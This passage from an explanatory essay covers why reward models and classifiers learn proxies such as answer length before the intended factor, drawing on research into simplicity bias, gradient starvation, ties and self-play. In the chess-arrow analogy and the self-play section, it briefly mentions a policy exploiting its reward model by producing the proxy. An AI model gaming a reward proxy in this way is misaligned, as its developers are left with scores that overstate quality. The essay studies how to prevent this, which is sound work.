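The table follows the essay grader from there. It assumes that length's weight settles at each stage before the argument's weight has moved much.

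| Stage | Points from length | Points from argument | Factor on the 90 ordinary pairs | Factor on the 10 exceptions | Pull on argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 12.5 |
| Length learned | 2.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Argument catches up | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Late | 1.12 | 4.00 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

The weight on length stops growing at 2.20 points, where the upward pull from the 90 ordinary pairs equals the downward pull from the 10 exceptions. The exceptions now supply half the pull on argument, though they are a tenth of the data. Once the argument adds more points than length takes away, the grader ranks the exceptions correctly too.

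*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives a general formula for the slowdown. If a proxy agrees with the label in a share λ of examples, learning the proxy reduces the pull on the intended factor to 4λ(1 − λ) of what it would have been without the correlation. For λ = 0.9 that is 0.36, which matches the fall from 12.5 to 4.5 in the table.

With still more training, length does not go to zero in this example. It approaches 1.10 points, half its peak, so padding an essay still pays. (Qiu and colleagues write that the proxy's best weight goes to zero as the model becomes certain of the intended factor, but their loss formula gives half the original weight.)

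If the longer essay wins in all 100 pairs, every pair raises the weight on length four times as much as the weight on argument. Length then accounts for 94 per cent of the margin in every pair at every checkpoint. More training makes the scores larger but can't shift weight from length to argument.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Deep networks are not weighted sums of fixed considerations, but experiments have found a similar order in them. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, followed networks through training on tasks such as telling pictures of animals from pictures of objects. They measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixels, could explain:

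I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

F stands for the network's predictions, Y for the labels and L for the linear classifier's predictions, and I is the information that one of these gives about another. The second term is the information that the network's predictions add about the labels once the linear classifier's predictions are known. On one task, when the network had just caught up with the linear classifier, this measure came to 80 per cent of the network's performance. A random classifier that was equally informative about the labels explained only 31 per cent. The network had therefore learned much the same thing as the linear classifier, rather than just matching its accuracy.

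The measure then stayed level until the end of training, which the team interprets as the network retaining its early, simple classifier. This is weaker evidence that the network still relied on that classifier than it seems, because a network that was always right would get the full value on this measure whatever it based its predictions on.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which features trained networks rely on in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each of the 50 features in their data predicted the class perfectly. One separated the classes with a single cut, and the other 49 needed four cuts each. Shuffling the 49 complex features among the examples did not affect the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the simple one reduced it to chance. When the researchers removed the simple feature before training, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and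 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

In a harder test for this bias, the simple feature was uninformative in a tenth of the examples, so it could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, while the complex features could still give 100 per cent. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. They got 98 to almost 100 per cent of their training examples right, but only 94 to 95 per cent of new ones. They had apparently memorised most of the training examples in which the simple feature was uninformative. Once an example is memorised, its factor is small, so further training on it changes the network little.

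Shah and colleagues also stacked handwritten digits on photographs of cars and trucks, and found that networks ignored the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later examined the highest-ranking components of networks trained on the same task, and reported that the networks generally do learn something about the photographs. Both findings can hold if what the networks learned about the photographs had little influence on their final answers.

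*Gradient starvation* is the shrinking factor's effect on the other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues define it more generally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). In their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two coupled features of unequal strength.

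Their best-known experiment used coloured digits. The colour usually matched the label in training and the opposite label in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7 per cent on the test, where guessing would score 50. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape agreed with only 75 per cent of the training labels, while colour agreed with about 85 per cent. Colour was the better predictor as well as the simpler one, so the result can't be due to starvation alone.

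Their proposed remedy replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. This keeps the margins small, so the factor stays large enough for the network to learn other features. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, although the team had used the test data to choose the settings. The network had learned to use shape, but it still relied on colour when it saw coloured images with no digit.

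Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks each best move with a red arrow. A network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. They argue that the harm comes from failing to learn chess, not from learning the arrows. In a reward model, though, learning the arrows would do harm even if the model also learned chess, because a policy could learn to draw them.

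### Proxies that fade during training

A proxy can also lose nearly all its weight. *Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) follows a linear classifier throughout training, both mathematically and in simulation. The examples formed two clusters, and an example's cluster predicted its label 90 per cent of the time. Another feature determined the label completely. The classifier first aligned with the difference between the clusters, then turned away from it and aligned almost perfectly with the feature that determined the label.

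The classifier learns a feature at a speed proportional to how much the examples vary along it. With the plotted settings, this variation was 16.1 for the proxy and 0.1 for the true rule, so the classifier learns the proxy 161 times as fast.

The proxy faded so completely partly because Jain and colleagues trained on squared errors, which also penalise a prediction for being too high. If the essay grader were trained on squared errors to bring every margin to exactly 1, length would first settle at 0.8 points and then fall to zero once the grader had learned the argument. The Bradley-Terry loss never penalises a margin for being too large, so half of length's peak remains. Value functions usually train on squared errors, so they may drop a redundant proxy that a reward model would keep.

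In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which used a classification loss close to the Bradley-Terry one, networks could learn the intended rule and still keep the proxy. The intended rule labelled strings of 1s and −1s by whether a certain set of positions held an odd or even number of −1s, and the proxy applied the same test to a smaller set. With a constant supply of new examples, the networks eventually learned the intended rule even when the proxy agreed with it 99 per cent of the time. When agreement was high, they also kept the proxy, mostly in separate neurons. At about 60 per cent agreement, the proxy faded as they learned the intended rule.

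### What the training pairs need

An intended factor can replace a proxy only if the training data contains pairs in which the proxy fails. Data from a narrow source may contain almost no such pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained policies on preference pairs whose answers all came from a single pair of language models. During training, the policies' implied scores ranked the pairs more accurately and by wider margins, but the policies did not improve to match. The study suggests that building pairs this way exposes systematic signals besides quality. A quirk of one model's style would be such a signal, and it could predict the label in nearly every pair.

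There must also be enough exceptions. The table gives the figures for the essay grader at different failure rates.

| Pairs in which length fails | Length's peak, in points | Pull on argument at that peak, compared with no correlation | Length's points in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.85 | 84% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 36% | 1.10 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 4% | 2.30 |
| None | No limit | Falls to zero | No limit |

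The absolute number of training examples also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus the bits needed for each example to encode what the rule fails to predict. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to state and 0.5 per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 per example. Beyond 2,500 examples, the intended rule gives the shorter description. Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training new networks on different amounts of coloured-digit data. Across their settings, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched rules had a correlation of 0.976.

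The labels on the exceptions have to be right. If hurried annotators chose the longer, worse essay in five of the ten exceptions, length and argument would each predict 95 labels correctly, and the loss would be lowest with equal weight on each. If the annotators got all ten wrong, length would predict every label. Errors spread evenly over all the pairs are much less harmful. With one label in ten wrong at random, the loss is lowest with no weight on length, because length doesn't help predict the label once the argument is known.

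Finally, training has to continue after the easy gains. Between the second and third rows of the essay grader's first table, the grader keeps ranking exactly 90 of the 100 pairs correctly while the weight it gives the argument grows. A developer who stopped when accuracy levelled off would keep a grader that relied only on length.

People go through a similar stage. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), participants had to learn a simple rule with exceptions. By the third block of trials, 47.6 per cent were following only the rule, and 25.4 per cent were following the rule and its exceptions. After a block in which they followed only the rule, people who had seen the simple cases first moved on to following the exceptions as well 39.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.4 per cent for people who saw all the cases mixed together.

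### Ties and changing sensitivities

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) show that, for simple policies, more data from the same source need not remove reliance on a proxy such as length. Preferred answers may be longer on average, or length may be correlated with quality, and a larger sample changes neither pattern. Neither pattern guarantees reliance on length, since both are present in the example with random errors, where the best weight for length is zero. They propose adding another kind of pair, called ties, in which two equally good answers differ in the proxy and the winner is chosen at random.

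A tie between answers that differ by one unit of length pulls length's weight towards zero with a strength of ½ × tanh(m/2), where m is the margin the model gives the longer answer. It doesn't change the argument's weight. In the late row of the grader's first table, the ordinary pairs and the exceptions pull length's weight in opposite directions, each with a total strength of about 0.5, so they roughly cancel. Ten ties would add a downward pull of 2.5. Ties can therefore remove the weight on a proxy that remains after training on exceptions.

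Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, found that the most useful ties are generally those with the largest margins. They trained a small language model to recommend hotels. Irrelevant details predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. The model got 92.1 per cent of the test right with 500 ties chosen by margin, compared with 74.6 per cent with 500 random ties. The irrelevant details were known in advance, whereas in ordinary preference data someone has to judge that two answers are equally good. In the comments on a post about the method, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, someone replying to a critic accepted that ties can't take the model beyond the available judgement if that judgement is itself only a better proxy.

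A reward model's sensitivity to surface features also appears to change as it trains. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to neutralise features such as formatting and wordiness in preferred answers, and gave less weight to pairs whose margin then changed a lot. Recomputing these sensitivities throughout training raised a small reward model's accuracy on pairs where the worse answer had the more elaborate style from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent, which is only chance level. When the sensitivities were measured just once, after a short warm-up, accuracy was 40.2 per cent, evidently because the early measurements no longer matched the model's sensitivities later in training. The published results do not include a curve of the sensitivities over training.

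### Fixed datasets and self-play

A fixed preference dataset contains the same exceptions on every pass, so a large network can memorise them without learning the intended factor, as Shah's networks seem to have done.

Self-play can keep producing exceptions to a crude rule. If AlphaZero's value estimate overrates material, its search will tend to win material even when this exposes the king, and the side that does so will lose some of those games. Those losses add positions to the training data in which extra material did not prevent defeat. The labels come from game results under the rules of chess rather than a hurried annotator's judgment, although results between weak players are still a noisy guide to which side stood better.

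New examples help only if the proxy fails in some of them. CoinRun generated endless new levels, but the coin was always in the same place until researchers randomised its position. Self-play also needs an opponent that can exploit the error. The Hex agent kept making moves in dead cells because a wasted move often did not affect whether it won.

When a chatbot's policy exploits its reward model, it also writes answers in which the proxy fails. Collecting new preferences on those answers would give the reward model useful counterexamples to the proxy, provided the annotators didn't make the same mistake.

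*Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers with a fixed training budget learned algorithmic tasks faster from a small, repeated set of examples than from a larger set used once.

### Cases that don't fit the usual order

Which features a network learns easily depends partly on the training algorithm. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digits marked with a misleading pixel. Muon learned the digit and the pixel at the same time. It did better than gradient descent when the pixel was bright, but worse when the pixel was faint, because gradient descent then favoured the digit.

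Some complex features also develop alongside simple ones. When Qiu and colleagues used rules built up in steps, where learning one part helps with the next, their networks learned the proxy and the intended rule together. In that setting, methods that look for a proxy in an early checkpoint worked badly.

A reward model's starting point matters even more. Its base model may already represent the quality of an argument clearly. In the essay example, raising the difference in argument from 0.25 to 1 would make the model's reliance on argument grow faster than its reliance on length from the first step. Marty and colleagues likewise expect pretraining to make complex rules easier to learn. Which considerations count as crude therefore depends on the network, and one that people find sophisticated may be learned first.

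The real cause may be frequency rather than simplicity. *Position* (2026), a review that calls for more study of training dynamics, suggests that networks may just favour patterns that occur often, and that frequent patterns in nature or in our datasets tend to be simple.

The length bias of the 2023 reward models probably came more from noisy labels and the difficulty of recognising a good answer than from length starving the intended factor of learning signal. In the models' three datasets, the longer answer won only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, a proxy that weak would leave the intended factor with 93 to 99 per cent of its normal signal, which makes starvation a poor explanation. Starvation may have been stronger than this if large gaps in length predicted the winner better than small ones, or if several proxies together were stronger than length alone.

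More data can even make networks rely on a proxy again. Marty and colleagues added watermarks to their digits that predicted the label well in training but were hard to learn, because there were many patterns to memorise. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied mainly on the digit, while those trained on much more relied on the watermarks. The habits of individual annotators could have a similar effect in preference data. A reward model could learn little about these habits from a small dataset, but with a very large one it might be useful for the model to learn which annotator's taste was likely to apply to a given prompt.
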